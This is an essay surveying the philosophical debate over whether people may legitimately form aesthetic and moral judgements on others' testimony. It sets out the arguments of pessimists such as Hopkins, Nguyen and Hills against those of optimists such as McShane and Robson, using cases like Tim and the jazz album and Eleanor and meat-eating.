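# Deferring to Others, and to AI, about What Is Valuable

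## What it means to take a value judgement on trust

Much of what people know comes from being told. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, and few of them see anything wrong with relying on it for ordinary subjects, but they disagree about relying on it for judgements of value. In *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, Nguyen (2017) compares two cases. In the first, a mechanic tells a driver that her car needs a muffler, and she believes him. In the second, an art teacher tells a student that Van Gogh's *Irises* is extraordinarily beautiful, and the student believes it without ever having seen the painting. Nguyen thinks the driver has done nothing odd, while the student seems to have gone wrong somewhere.

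People can take some claims about paintings on trust. Nobody would object if the student learned from her teacher that *Irises* has spots of pure purple and that thick dark lines border the flowers. Her conclusion would be more doubtful if she then worked out from those details, still without looking, how good the whole painting is. Yet people accept a medical specialist's considered judgement when the specialist has only heard a patient's physical details over the phone.

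### Testimony and deference

An evaluative judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, beautiful, admirable, wrong and so on. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, contrasts the evaluative properties of artworks with descriptive ones, such as the size of a painting, the key of a sonata or the author of a novel. It is fairly easy to say how we find out an artwork's descriptive properties, but there is considerable disagreement about how to judge its evaluative ones. A verdict is an evaluative judgement with no "probably" attached, such as "it is beautiful" or "it was wrong".

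Most of the debate concerns pure testimony, a bare statement that something is so. In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, Robert Hopkins (2011) defines it as cases where the hearer learns something because the informant claims it, independently of any evidence he offers. Someone who says only that a Matisse is beautiful has given pure testimony. A newspaper review usually contains much more. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, points out that a speaker can supply so much description that the hearer judges from the description alone and does not take the speaker's evaluation on trust.

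To defer is to believe something because another person says so, without checking that claim for oneself. Jon Robson and Rebecca Wallbank, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), add that someone who is told about a painting's merits still defers if she looks into the speaker's track record or asks whether the speaker has something to gain by lying. She stops deferring when she goes to look at the painting. Since a person can take considerable care and still defer, an objection to gullibility is not by itself an objection to deference.

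### Five things to do with a remark

A hearer has several options short of deferring, and one of Nguyen's cases helps to separate them. Tim has heard a new jazz album a few times at a friend's house and didn't like it. Jane, a jazz musician whose taste he thinks extraordinary, tells him that he is missing its brilliance. Suppose her remark is just "this album is brilliant". Tim can do at least five things with it:

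- He can ignore it.
- He can listen again because of it. This is what he does in the original case: he buys a copy and gives it a number of serious listens.
- He can raise the probability that it is true, and say that the album is probably brilliant, or that he has this on good authority.
- He can believe it outright, with no qualification. Nguyen's term for this is "doxastic repetition" (*doxastic* means "to do with belief").
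- He can act on it, treating the album as brilliant for some practical purpose, such as choosing a present for a friend who loves jazz.

Outright belief is the clear case of deference. Listening again is also an action, but Tim does it so that he can judge for himself, whereas if he buys the present he is relying on Jane's judgement.

It may be reasonable to act on someone else's value judgement without having enough grounds to believe it. In *Beauty and Testimony*, Hopkins (2000) imagines someone who has never seen the Picos de Europa, a mountain range in northern Spain, even in pictures, but is told by a walking companion with refined taste that they are beautiful. She plans a holiday there, perhaps giving up some other project for it, and she need not be irrational, even if she cites the beauty of the mountains as her main reason for going. Her companion's word therefore seems to give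 her some grounds. Hopkins doubts that it gives her enough to believe, before she sets out, that the Picos are beautiful, and he finds it odder still to say that she knows it. Perhaps she is going only to see whether her companion was right.

The holiday is weak evidence that she believes the claim, because people can sensibly act on very slight reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone choosing between two unfamiliar novels may follow a friend's tip because they have no other way to decide, while thinking that the tip carries hardly any weight.

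Repeating the remark to a third person is a separate matter. Someone who says that the film *Doubt* is great without having seen it will mislead people, because they will assume that he formed his own view of it. If he begins with "according to a friend of mine", the remark no longer sounds odd. Hopkins uses this example in his 2011 paper to separate discomfort about what people say from discomfort about what they believe. He thinks that some discomfort about belief remains, and that the dispute over deference is about this remaining discomfort.

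### The asymmetry

Philosophers who find a special problem in taking value judgements on trust usually compare testimony about value with testimony about ordinary matters, and compare the person who has only heard about a thing's value with the person who has experienced it.

Colour is a good test for both, because people judge colour, like beauty, by responding to the thing in front of them. If the walking companion says that the flag of Asturias is a distinctive shade of purple, the hearer can come to know the flag's colour without having seen it. Hopkins concludes that it explains nothing to say that a judgement of beauty must rest on a response, since a judgement of colour must too. An explanation has to show why the response apparently has to be the hearer's own for beauty, when somebody else's is enough for colour.

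Hopkins also thinks that several people's reports combine differently when they are about beauty. Suppose several witnesses to a crime each think, without being sure, that the attacker wore a red top. An inspector who interviews them all may have better grounds for believing it than any one of them has. But suppose several viewers of a lush, heavily Romantic painting are each inclined to find it very beautiful, though they worry that its lushness is a fault. Hopkins thinks that someone who hears all their reports without seeing the painting is no better placed than each of them to judge whether it is beautiful.

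This evidence is delicate because it consists of reactions to imagined cases. The last example will not persuade a reader who thinks that the hesitant viewers do support one another. It is also unclear whether people behave as the asymmetry implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robson's argument that people are poor judges of where their aesthetic opinions come from, and take more of them from others than they think. It also cites experimental work by James Andow which suggests that non-philosophers are more sceptical than most philosophers about testimony in general. If so, some of their reluctance to accept testimony about beauty may come from this general scepticism.

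### Kant's hundred voices and Wollheim's principle

The best-known historical statement of the asymmetry comes from Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). In section 33 he describes a man who does not find some building, view or poem beautiful, and who cannot be brought to sincere agreement by a hundred people praising it. He may pretend to like it so as not to seem lacking in taste. He may even begin to wonder whether he has seen enough things of that kind to judge, much as someone who sees a wood in the distance starts to doubt his eyes when everyone else sees a town. What others saw can be adequate proof that he is wrong about the wood, but what pleased them "can never serve him as the ground of an aesthetic judgement". Their disagreement may rightly make him suspicious of his own view of the object's beauty, but it can never convince him that he is wrong.

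So Kant allows Tim to listen again but not to believe Jane outright. In the preceding section of the book, Kant describes a young poet who continues to think his poem beautiful even though the public and his friends disagree. The poet later changes his mind of his own accord, once practice has sharpened his judgement. Kant calls this autonomy, and he calls it heteronomy when a person lets the judgements of others determine his own. He also thinks that taste needs good examples more than any other talent does, but that people should use them to find their own way rather than merely imitate them.

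The man in the passage has looked at the building, whereas the art student has not seen *Irises*. Hopkins argues that this difference doesn't matter, and he takes Kant to mean that other people's opinions never supply decent grounds for a judgement of beauty. That is a natural reading, though it goes further than the example. Hopkins also finds a tension in Kant's position. Kant holds that anyone who calls a flower beautiful demands everyone's agreement, as if beauty were an objective property of the flower. But if a speaker may demand that others agree, it is puzzling that others may not agree on the speaker's word.

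Richard Wollheim gave the standard modern statement of the acquaintance principle in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. The principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and cannot pass from one person to another "except within very narrow limits". This appears to exclude testimony for two reasons, because testimony gives no first-hand experience and always passes a judgement from one person to another. Wollheim thought he was recording a consensus and offered little argument for the principle.

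The principle's wording has caused trouble ever since. Brian Laetz, whom Fileva discusses, observes that a photograph is enough for concluding that Audrey Hepburn was beautiful, so "first-hand experience" cannot require standing in front of the object itself. "Judgement" may mean either belief or appreciation, which is experiencing a thing's value for oneself rather than knowing that it has value. Nobody thinks that a bare report can supply appreciation, so if "judgement" means appreciation, the principle is true but settles nothing about belief. "Must" may state a condition on knowing that something is beautiful, or some other rule about forming opinions.

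Wollheim also contrasted aesthetic judgements with moral ones, as though people could freely pass moral knowledge to one another. Fileva replies that philosophers are at least as sceptical about moral testimony as about aesthetic testimony, and she cites Julia Driver, who accepts aesthetic testimony but rejects moral testimony.

### Pessimism and optimism

Pessimists hold that something is wrong with forming value judgements by deferring to others. Optimists hold that such deference can be legitimate under the right conditions. The labels come from Hopkins, who argues in his 2011 paper that the two sides differ in kind, not degree. An optimist can accept that trustworthy judges of film are harder to find than trustworthy mechanics, and deny only that taking a film judge's word is wrong in principle. Fileva is such an optimist. She would believe a randomly chosen person about the weather but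 not about a work of art, but she thinks people may defer to a better judge even against their own impression.

Few pessimists forbid all reliance on testimony. Some accept that testimony can justify the belief that a thing is probably beautiful, but deny that it can justify anything stronger. Fileva thinks this position hardly deserves the name of pessimism. Most pessimists can let Tim listen again without conceding anything. They object to reaching a verdict on the basis of testimony, but disagree about what is wrong with it.

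On the view Hopkins calls unavailability, the hearer gets no knowledge from the speaker's word, perhaps because there are no truths about beauty to pass on, or because people disagree so much that nobody can pick out the reliable informants. On the view he calls unusability, testimony can meet every condition for giving knowledge, but some further norm still forbids the hearer to form the belief that way. The norm might, for example, require hearers to understand for themselves why the thing is beautiful or why the act is wrong.

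An idealised case separates unavailability from unusability. Suppose a filmgoer has compared a friend's verdicts with the films themselves many times and found them nearly always right. The friend now says that a new film is excellent. The film is in fact excellent, and nothing made this unlikely beforehand. Ordinary inductive reasoning then seems enough for the filmgoer to know that it is excellent. Anyone who grants this but still feels that she should hold off judging the film until she has seen it must object to something other than a lack of knowledge. Hopkins counts the case in favour of unusability. A defender of unavailability can answer that hearers do not normally reason this way but simply inherit what the speaker knows, and that this normal route may fail for beauty. Hopkins himself argued in 2000 that the normal route does not apply to beauty. By 2011 he found the answer unconvincing,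 partly because it leaves the inductive route open and so does not show what is wrong with taking it.

The idea of knowledge that one ought not to use sounds odd, so Hopkins illustrates it with the behaviour of experts. A historian may think a colleague's judgement is at least as good as her own, and accept that his word offers her knowledge on a question central to her field. She may still decline to adopt his view until she has followed the reasoning herself, because settling such questions is part of her job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rachel McKinnon has questioned whether such examples involve a norm against using available knowledge.

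### Merit and verdict

Both camps have mostly argued about cases in which Jane says that the album is brilliant and Tim comes to believe that it is. Drawing on a theory of value called sensibility theory, Nguyen suggests that Jane may also be a source for a merit claim, the claim that a thing deserves a certain response, such as being found beautiful, feared or blamed. On his proposal, Tim can learn from Jane that the album merits being found beautiful, but he can affirm that it is beautiful only after responding to it himself.

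A hearer may not be able to accept on another person's word that a thing merits a response without also adopting that person's verdict. If "it merits being found beautiful" means the same as "it is beautiful", then Tim has deferred to Jane's verdict by accepting the first claim on her word.

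## The case against taking value judgements on trust

If Jane is a reliable judge and the album really is brilliant, a pessimist has to name something that Tim still lacks when he takes her word for it. Philosophers have suggested a grasp of what makes the album brilliant, the activity of working that out, a taste of his own, and a well-trained ear. It is much easier to agree that Tim would be better off with all of these than to show that he should not believe Jane until he has them.

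### Grasping the grounds

In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, Hopkins states a condition that would rule out holding aesthetic beliefs on trust alone. Under this condition, which he calls the Requirement, a person has the right to an aesthetic belief only if she grasps the aesthetic grounds for it, meaning the facts that make it true. If a pot is beautiful, the grounds might include its shape, colouring and surface texture. She must appreciate how these features bear on the pot's beauty, as well as know that it has them.

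Bare testimony cannot meet this condition. Suppose someone believes that the pot is beautiful because her informant has usually been right about pots. Her grounds for this belief are facts about the informant. If she simply accepts what he tells her, she has no grounds of her own. Either way, she has not grasped what makes the pot beautiful.

The Requirement is more permissive than the acquaintance principle in one respect. Suppose there were a true rule that any pot with certain proportions is beautiful because of those proportions. Someone who knew the rule and a pot's measurements could work out that the pot was beautiful, and why, without seeing it. The Requirement might allow her to believe that the pot is beautiful, but the acquaintance principle would not.

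Hopkins offers the Requirement as a possible "norm of use", his name for the kind of rule that the unusability view needs. Some philosophers doubt that there can be such rules. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and to amount to knowledge if possible, so if Jane's word gives Tim knowledge, there seems to be nothing to object to. Hopkins replies that a norm of use only requires people to hold back from believing, and never requires them to believe something for reasons unconnected with its truth. His historian, who checks her colleague's reasoning for herself, may think that she ought to make the effort even though she expects to end up with no more justification than her colleague's word already gives her. So she need not be setting a higher standard for knowledge in her own field.

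According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills has considered another solution, that moral judgements may not be beliefs but a related state of mind, which she calls "uliefs". Uliefs would be held to a standard of understanding rather than knowledge.

People choose films on their friends' recommendations, and nobody thinks this is wrong. Hopkins explains this by proposing that a norm of use lapses when a person can neither stay neutral nor settle the question for herself. Someone who wants to see one film tonight cannot see them all first, and choosing at random is risky, so she may take her friend's word. Once she has seen the film, the norm applies again and she should give her friend's view no weight.

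The difficult case is a viewer who leaves the cinema undecided. If her friend's opinion was evidence before the film, it is hard to see why it should not be evidence afterwards, and an optimist would let it decide the matter. Hopkins thinks she must remain undecided, though he admits he cannot persuade a determined optimist otherwise. Ordinary behaviour does not clearly support him either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian Laetz's observation that people ask others for help in judging a work when their own feelings about it are mixed.

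If the Requirement holds, Tim may not believe Jane, however reliable she is. But Hopkins does not claim that it holds, and he says he does not know what would give such a norm its authority. He can at least see where an explanation might begin for morality. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that moral rules have authority over people only if they understand those rules as laws they give themselves. T. M. Scanlon holds that morality is essentially about being able to show others that one's demands rest on more than personal considerations. Hopkins finds no equally natural starting point for beauty.

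### Moral understanding

The best-known example in the moral debate comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises some moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She believes it because she knows the friend is normally trustworthy and reliable.

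Even if Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, she doesn't understand why. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Hills's view that moral understanding is a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Eleanor has gained none of these abilities. She could not explain to her family why she has given up meat, and if somebody offered her oysters, she would have to ask her friend whether eating them is wrong too.

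Hills's argument needs a further premise about why this lack matters. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses the possibilities that people should try to gain and use moral understanding instead of trusting others, and that trusting others damages their character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* relates the first to Kant's idea that people should do their duty because it is their duty, and notes that Hills and Sarah McGrath both think deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Eleanor does the right thing when she refuses a steak, assuming her friend was correct. But she refuses it because of what her friend said. If her friend had said eating meat was fine, Eleanor would have eaten the steak, and either way her decision would not have been based on anything about animals.

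This shows fairly convincingly that something is missing, but it is less clear that Eleanor should have disregarded her friend. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us at best knowledge, and that understanding matters in ways knowledge does not, for example through its connection with virtue. It replies that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony would not obviously give anyone more understanding. Eleanor can believe her friend, stop eating meat today, and spend the next month thinking about why. Perhaps most people stop thinking once they have an answer. That would be a reason to be careful about deferring, but it would not make the belief illegitimate.

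Philosophers also disagree about how far understanding differs from knowledge. Sliwa thinks moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception of it is too narrow. If Sliwa is right, Eleanor lacks a general ability to acquire moral knowledge, but this does not count against the one piece of knowledge she has.

Suppose the friend now tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because of what it does to animals. Eleanor can state a reason, but she has taken it on trust as well. On Hills's view she may still lack understanding, since a person can repeat an explanation without being able to apply it to a new case. Jones and Schroeter (2014) credit Hills with drawing attention to such examples, but they count it against a view if it denies that people can be correctly oriented towards reasons through testimony. They also find the intuition against moral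 testimony less robust here than when the hearer learns only that something is wrong.

*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) makes a more general objection to the view that deference is objectionable because the person deferring lacks understanding. People often make moral judgements by intuition, without understanding why they are true. For example, most people react differently to different versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley but another person will die as a result. Philosophers have struggled to say what the relevant difference between the versions is. Yet few philosophers tell people to give up their intuitions until they can explain them. If a lack of understanding made deference objectionable, it should make relying on unexplained intuitions objectionable too.

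The same objection applies to the Requirement, because people often find a melody lovely without being able to say why. Hopkins could answer that a listener may hear how the notes work together even if she cannot put it into words. That seems reasonable for music, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for someone with a bare intuition that an act is wrong.

### Engagement

Hopkins left open why a norm against using testimony should govern judgements of beauty. Nguyen's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020) offers an answer based on games. It starts by distinguishing the goal people pursue during an activity from their purpose in taking it up. Nguyen and his wife both try hard to win at board games, but neither reads strategy guides alone, because the games would stop being exciting if one became much better than the other. They aim to win for the sake of the contest, and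 Nguyen calls this "striving play".

He thinks appreciating art has the same structure. People try to judge a painting correctly, and they look again to make sure they have missed nothing, but they do it for the sake of looking, interpreting and comparing. If correct judgements were the purpose, they should defer to experts. Someone who defers is like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line, because she reaches her goal without doing the activity that made it worth pursuing.

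Nguyen imagines a museum visitor called Brandon who always rents the audio tour. Brandon looks at the paintings the tour selects, finds the details it mentions, and accepts its judgements only once he can see the relevant qualities for himself. He satisfies the acquaintance principle, since he has seen everything he judges. Nguyen still thinks Brandon's aesthetic life is impoverished, because he never decides what to pay attention to or comes up with his own interpretation.

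Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of intellectual autonomy to explain why nobody complains about patients who trust their doctors. A person has direct autonomy over a judgement when she grasps the reasons for it herself, and indirect autonomy when she grasps only her reasons for trusting the source. No one can master all of modern science, so people can hope for only indirect autonomy over most of it. But they demand direct autonomy when appreciating art, because little of the activity would be left without it.

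This account also explains the puzzle of why Jane's opinion could give Tim a reason to doubt his own judgement but no reason to adopt hers. On Nguyen's view, people have shaped the practice of appreciation to encourage engagement. Its norms let Jane's remark raise doubts, which send Tim back to the album, but don't let him simply adopt her opinion, because then he could stop listening.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who defers has the same opportunities for engagement as one who doesn't, and differs only in not having suspended judgement first. Nguyen's taxi comparison works because a runner who arrives by taxi has not run the race and is unlikely to go back and run it, whereas the art student who believes her teacher about *Irises* can still spend an afternoon in front of it. Nguyen also compares deferring to turning to the last page of a mystery novel, but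 learning that a novel is superb doesn't spoil it as learning who the murderer is does. People often read a book attentively because they already believe it is superb. Riggle's *Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* raises other objections, including that Nguyen misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief and that his account conflicts with the restrictions on aesthetic testimony that it should explain.

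Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a limited prohibition. Nguyen grants that testimony can pass on aesthetic knowledge. He also allows an art historian tracing the spread of a style to defer about which works have it, because the historian wants correct answers and is not taking part in the activity the rule protects. The rule is like the one in free climbing against pulling on the rope, which makes sense for someone who wants to climb but doesn't apply to someone who just needs to reach the top. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen (2023) puts the point more strongly, arguing that people could use aesthetic testimony but avoid it because they have adopted social norms against it.

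The argument also does not extend easily to Eleanor. If she thinks about eating meat, she presumably wants to find out whether it is wrong, and she would have misunderstood the question if she cared mainly about how interesting it was to answer. Nguyen himself notes that people usually think moral autonomy is compatible with a good deal of guidance, especially guidance that helps them get things right.

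### Personality and virtue

Other arguments concern the kind of person who defers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jerrold Levinson and Nick Riggle the view that deferring threatens a person's aesthetic personality. Tastes and attachments help define people and give them a sense of their place in the world. A woman who has loved a singer since her teens might read a respected critic who dismisses the songs as sentimental. If she takes the critic's word and drops the singer, her opinions may become more accurate, but she also gives up an attachment that was part of who she was. If she did this with every critic, she would have little taste of her own left.

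People's tastes change anyway, and they are usually glad of it. Few adults wish they had kept all their favourites from the age of eight. So a defender of this argument has to explain why it is worse to abandon an attachment because of a critic than because of age or experience. One possible explanation is that new experience develops a person's existing taste, while a critic's opinion merely replaces it. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with deferring when a person has no opinion to replace, as when the art student accepts that *Irises* is beautiful.

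Felix Bräuer's version of the argument covers that case, because it does not depend on abandoning anything. He argues that people are attached, "for better or for worse", to an ideal of authenticity, of living in a way that is true to themselves and does not imitate anybody else. A borrowed judgement doesn't reflect who the borrower is. This may well explain why people feel uneasy about the student, but it does less to show that their unease is justified, since Bräuer does not insist that the attachment is a good one. Both versions show that someone whose aesthetic beliefs were nearly all borrowed would lack something that most people want, but neither shows that a borrowed belief is impermissible.

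The corresponding argument about morality concerns virtue, and Fileva attributes versions of it to Robert Howell and Roger Crisp. Crisp accepts that people may acquire moral knowledge by deferring and use it to act rightly, but he thinks they do not become virtuous or wise that way. A fully virtuous person grasps moral principles and sees how they apply to the case in front of her. Hills similarly says, as quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who depends on testimony only has access to one. If Eleanor depends on a friend's good moral judgement and the friend moves away or becomes less reliable, Eleanor has no way to tell what is right.

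Fileva replies that a method can fall short of the ideal without being inappropriate. A wise person would both understand the reasons and have suitable feelings about them. Most people form moral beliefs with only one of the two, by following an argument that doesn't move them or by trusting a gut feeling they can't defend, and nobody tells them to suspend judgement. The virtue argument therefore describes an ideal Eleanor can aspire to, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to believe her friend in the meantime. Crisp himself defines pessimism as the view that there is something "morally or epistemically regrettable" about moral deference, which doesn't imply that deference is inappropriate.

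### Developing one's own faculties

Madeleine Ransom and Errol Lord worry about what deference does to a person's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their worry to giving a child a calculator for her maths homework. She gets the right answers, but she doesn't learn how to find them, and she may not understand them well enough to apply them elsewhere. Similarly, a person who accepts a critic's verdict on a painting may learn a truth about art, but she passes up a chance to train her eye and may be less able to discover other truths later.

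Unlike the Requirement, this argument opposes deferring on the ground that correct judgements are valuable. It is also easier to test against experience than claims about who has a right to a belief, because it implies that people who habitually defer will be worse judges. But it applies mostly to habits. Borrowing one opinion about a painting will not make anyone a worse judge of art, just as using a calculator once does not make a child worse at arithmetic.

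Ransom and Lord accept that deference can sometimes be valuable, especially for complete novices who need help getting started. Someone who has never listened to jazz may not hear anything worth attending to in Jane's album unless she first accepts that there is something there. Rebecca Wallbank and Andrew Reisner go further and argue that a belief accepted from someone else can lead a person to investigate further, particularly if she has no confidence in her own judgement. Lord regards his own position as fairly optimistic. He thinks deference is less than ideal but can still be permissible and even useful.

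### A presumption against moral deference

None of these arguments supports an outright ban on moral deference, and Fileva thinks pessimists should stop defending one. She is an optimist about art but a moderate pessimist about morality. She claims that moral deference needs a special reason in each case, and that deference on ordinary factual matters needs no comparable reason. Special reasons are sometimes easy to find. Children and very drunk adults may defer. A capable adult may also defer when a great deal is at stake and someone else is more likely to be right, as David Enoch has argued about the justness of a war. Someone who could easily calculate a restaurant tip can let a friend do it because she can't be bothered, but that would be a poor excuse for letting the friend decide whether a war is just.

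A presumption of this kind is compatible with the ordinary practice of asking friends for moral advice. Often the person who asks weighs the answer against her own view, so she isn't deferring. Sometimes she has to act by tomorrow, and the need to get it right outweighs the objection to deferring. But if she has plenty of time, adopts the answer solely because her friend gave it, and goes on believing it indefinitely, her case looks much like Eleanor's. Optimists can still say that the discomfort about Eleanor comes from something else, such as disagreement about eating meat.

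Fileva rejects the arguments from understanding and virtue as justifications for the presumption, for the reasons already given. She also rejects Enoch's suggestion that people expect a moral judgement to come with an appropriate emotion, since someone can properly judge that a calamity in a distant country is terrible without feeling distressed. Nor does Fileva think that autonomy justifies the presumption. A person who defers keeps her indirect autonomy because she still chooses whom to trust, and it is unclear why more should be required in morality than in medicine. A person who follows an intuition she cannot explain also has only indirect autonomy over her judgement.

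Fileva thinks all these accounts go wrong by focusing on the believer in isolation. Her explanation is that people in Western societies treat moral questions as a shared responsibility, much like political self-government. They expect every competent adult to help work out the answers, and they count everyone's arguments and intuitions as evidence. To keep people in practice, they discourage remarks such as "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is". They do not treat physics this way, because they do not think asking everybody would improve it.

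Fileva mentions religious societies in which believers consult a holy book or a religious authority about what is valuable, and traditional ones that defer to elders. The conservative philosopher John Kekes defends moral authorities and thinks people can live well under their guidance. Fileva answers that such a life may compromise a person's dignity. She quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's wisdom for years and reflects at the end that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. She also argues that a moral authority may turn out to be selfish or bad, and that even a very wise one cannot take in every perspective, so a community is more likely to reach the truth if it consults everyone.

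This is the most developed justification for a norm of use in morality, and it resembles a point that Hopkins considers about scholars. A field catches more errors when its members insist on checking one another's arguments, even if each would do just as well by trusting a colleague. Fileva in effect expects every adult to check moral claims as historians check claims in their field. But her claim about reaching the truth is empirical, and she offers no data for it. She also accepts that most people know someone wiser than they are about some moral questions, which makes it less obvious that morality differs from physics in the way her argument requires.

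The community's need for independent judgements also doesn't determine what a person may believe. Fileva gives the example of a reviewer who shouldn't adopt the verdict of a second, better-qualified reviewer of the same manuscript, because the editor wants two independent reports. But the first reviewer can honestly report how the manuscript struck her and still believe that her colleague is probably right. Eleanor could likewise tell other people what she herself makes of the arguments about meat, if she has thought about them, while believing what her friend told her.

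## The case for taking value judgements on trust

Optimists think Eleanor may believe a reliable person who says eating meat is wrong without understanding why it is, and Tim may believe the album is brilliant without hearing what makes it so. Their main argument starts from how testimony works on other subjects. If some claims about value are true, and some people are good at telling which, those people know things that others don't. People who know something can usually pass it on by telling someone who has reason to trust them. So unless something about value prevents this, Tim can learn from Jane that the album is brilliant, just as the driver can learn about her muffler from the mechanic.

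Pessimists must then explain why we can't take value judgements on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Robson's view that if aesthetic judgements are anything like ordinary beliefs, optimism more or less follows. Cain Todd seems to accept this connection but concludes that aesthetic judgements are not beliefs.

### The No Difference Thesis

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends the case for trusting testimony about morality. Epistemic pessimists think that moral testimony does not pass on warrant, the kind of support a belief needs to count as knowledge, in the way that other testimony does. McShane's No Difference Thesis is that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on warrant.

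The main support for the thesis comes from general theories of testimony, which fall into two families. Reductionists think a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker, such as evidence of her honesty and track record. Non-reductionists think he may believe her without such evidence, as long as he has no reason to doubt her. McShane argues that all the major current theories in both families support the thesis.

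Eleanor's case suggests why we might take value judgements on trust. She knows that her friend is normally trustworthy and reliable, which is the kind of reason reductionists require for believing testimony. Nothing in the story gives her a reason to doubt her friend, so non-reductionists should be satisfied too. Neither condition depends on what the testimony is about. Pessimists could add a further condition for moral claims, but they would need a reason other than their discomfort about Eleanor.

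McShane presents this as a prima facie case, meaning one that stands unless somebody finds a good objection. McShane then considers five attempts by pessimists to undermine the thesis, argues that all of them fail, and concludes that people are justified in accepting the thesis as long as no other compelling criticism turns up.

The parallel debate about beauty shows how hard it is to find an objection that rules out only testimony. If a pessimist says there are no truths about beauty, then Jane has nothing to pass on, but she also couldn't have learned that the album was brilliant by listening to it. Denying that value judgements describe facts may not help the pessimist either. Allan Gibbard thinks that moral judgements express the acceptance of norms, but he still holds that the fact that someone else finds a norm credible can count in favour of accepting it.

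Another objection is that nobody can fully understand the claim that a painting is beautiful without experiencing its particular beauty. Malcolm Budd replies that a person can understand the claim that something is green without having seen its exact shade. She needs only some experience of green things, and perhaps understanding that a painting is beautiful likewise requires only some experience of beautiful things.

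The No Difference Thesis concerns only warrant. Hopkins could accept it and still say that a norm of use forbids Eleanor from believing her friend. So even if McShane is right, the thesis refutes only the unavailability view.

Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, challenge the wider assumption that moral beliefs are subject to their own norms. They argue that, on careful reflection, this assumption is less intuitive than its defenders suppose, and that optimism is the more natural view.

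A compromise would be to let testimony change moral judgements but not create them. Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore this view in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. The view treats testimony as evidence of how well someone has judged an act (higher-order evidence), rather than direct evidence of whether the act is wrong (first-order evidence). If Eleanor had already decided that eating meat was fine, her friend's disagreement might suggest that she had made a mistake, and she could reasonably revise her view. But if she had no view, she could not reasonably form one on her friend's word. An optimist will find it strange that the same remark should count only if Eleanor has already made up her mind.

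### Judgements people already accept second-hand

Many people who have never read Homer are confident that he was a great poet. In his paper on the test of time, Robson argues that pessimists cannot easily account for this confidence. Hume and Samuel Johnson thought that lasting esteem was the best test of a work's value. On Robson's version of the test, a judgement passes if suitable critics in many different periods have endorsed it, and someone who learns that it has passed can often come to know that the work is excellent. But she learns this from what the critics said and wrote, so anyone who relies on the test is relying on testimony, often at second or third hand.

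A pessimist might answer that we have other evidence, such as the large sums people paid for a painting or the reasons they gave for admiring it. Robson replies that such evidence rarely lasts as long or spreads as widely as critics' statements. People often know that critics admire *The Marriage of Figaro* without knowing any of their reasons. Besides, most of the principles pessimists use to exclude testimony would also exclude inferring a painting's beauty from its price.

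Robson doesn't think failing the test shows that a work is bad. The work may have been lost, or critics may have dismissed it because of the artist's sex, race or class. A sceptic might wonder whether the same prejudices also led critics to overpraise some of the works that passed, although critics from very different periods are less likely to have shared those prejudices.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seem more willing to accept testimony on natural beauty, lost works of art, mathematical proofs and verdicts that have become common knowledge. Fileva says she can justifiably believe there are great poems in Chinese, although she hasn't read any. A pessimist could say that her own rule covers only judgements about particular objects, but Fileva thinks the pessimist would then have to explain why a single poem should differ from a whole class of poems.

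Pessimists can explain some of these examples away. Simon Blackburn points out that what sounds like a person's own aesthetic judgement may be a report of the general view. If someone says that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world, the charitable reading is that he is describing her reputation, since he can hardly have compared her with millions of women nobody knows anything about. Some people who praise Homer without having read him may also be reporting his reputation. This explanation is less convincing for a walker who says that the next valley is beautiful because her friend has told her so.

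Keren Gorodeisky notes that people sometimes spend a great deal of time and money on works that friends or critics have praised. Slight grounds may be enough for following a friend's tip about a novel, but such heavy spending is hard to explain unless people are at least close to knowing that the works are good. The same would apply to the woman who gives up another project to visit the Picos de Europa. Gorodeisky herself uses the point to argue for the unusability view.

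### Rare experts and unproven ones

If testimony about beauty can give knowledge, optimists need to explain why the art student who believes her teacher about *Irises* still seems to have gone wrong. Few insist that she hasn't. Most try to explain the discomfort without appealing to a special rule about value.

Aaron Meskin's explanation is that testimony about art is mostly unreliable. He thinks people are more likely to be insincere about art than about other subjects, because of snobbery, and more likely to judge it incompetently, because they lack the education. Someone may praise an opera because he wants to seem cultivated, or because he has heard too few operas to tell a good one from a bad one. Meskin sees no reason in principle why a sincere and competent judge could not pass on knowledge.

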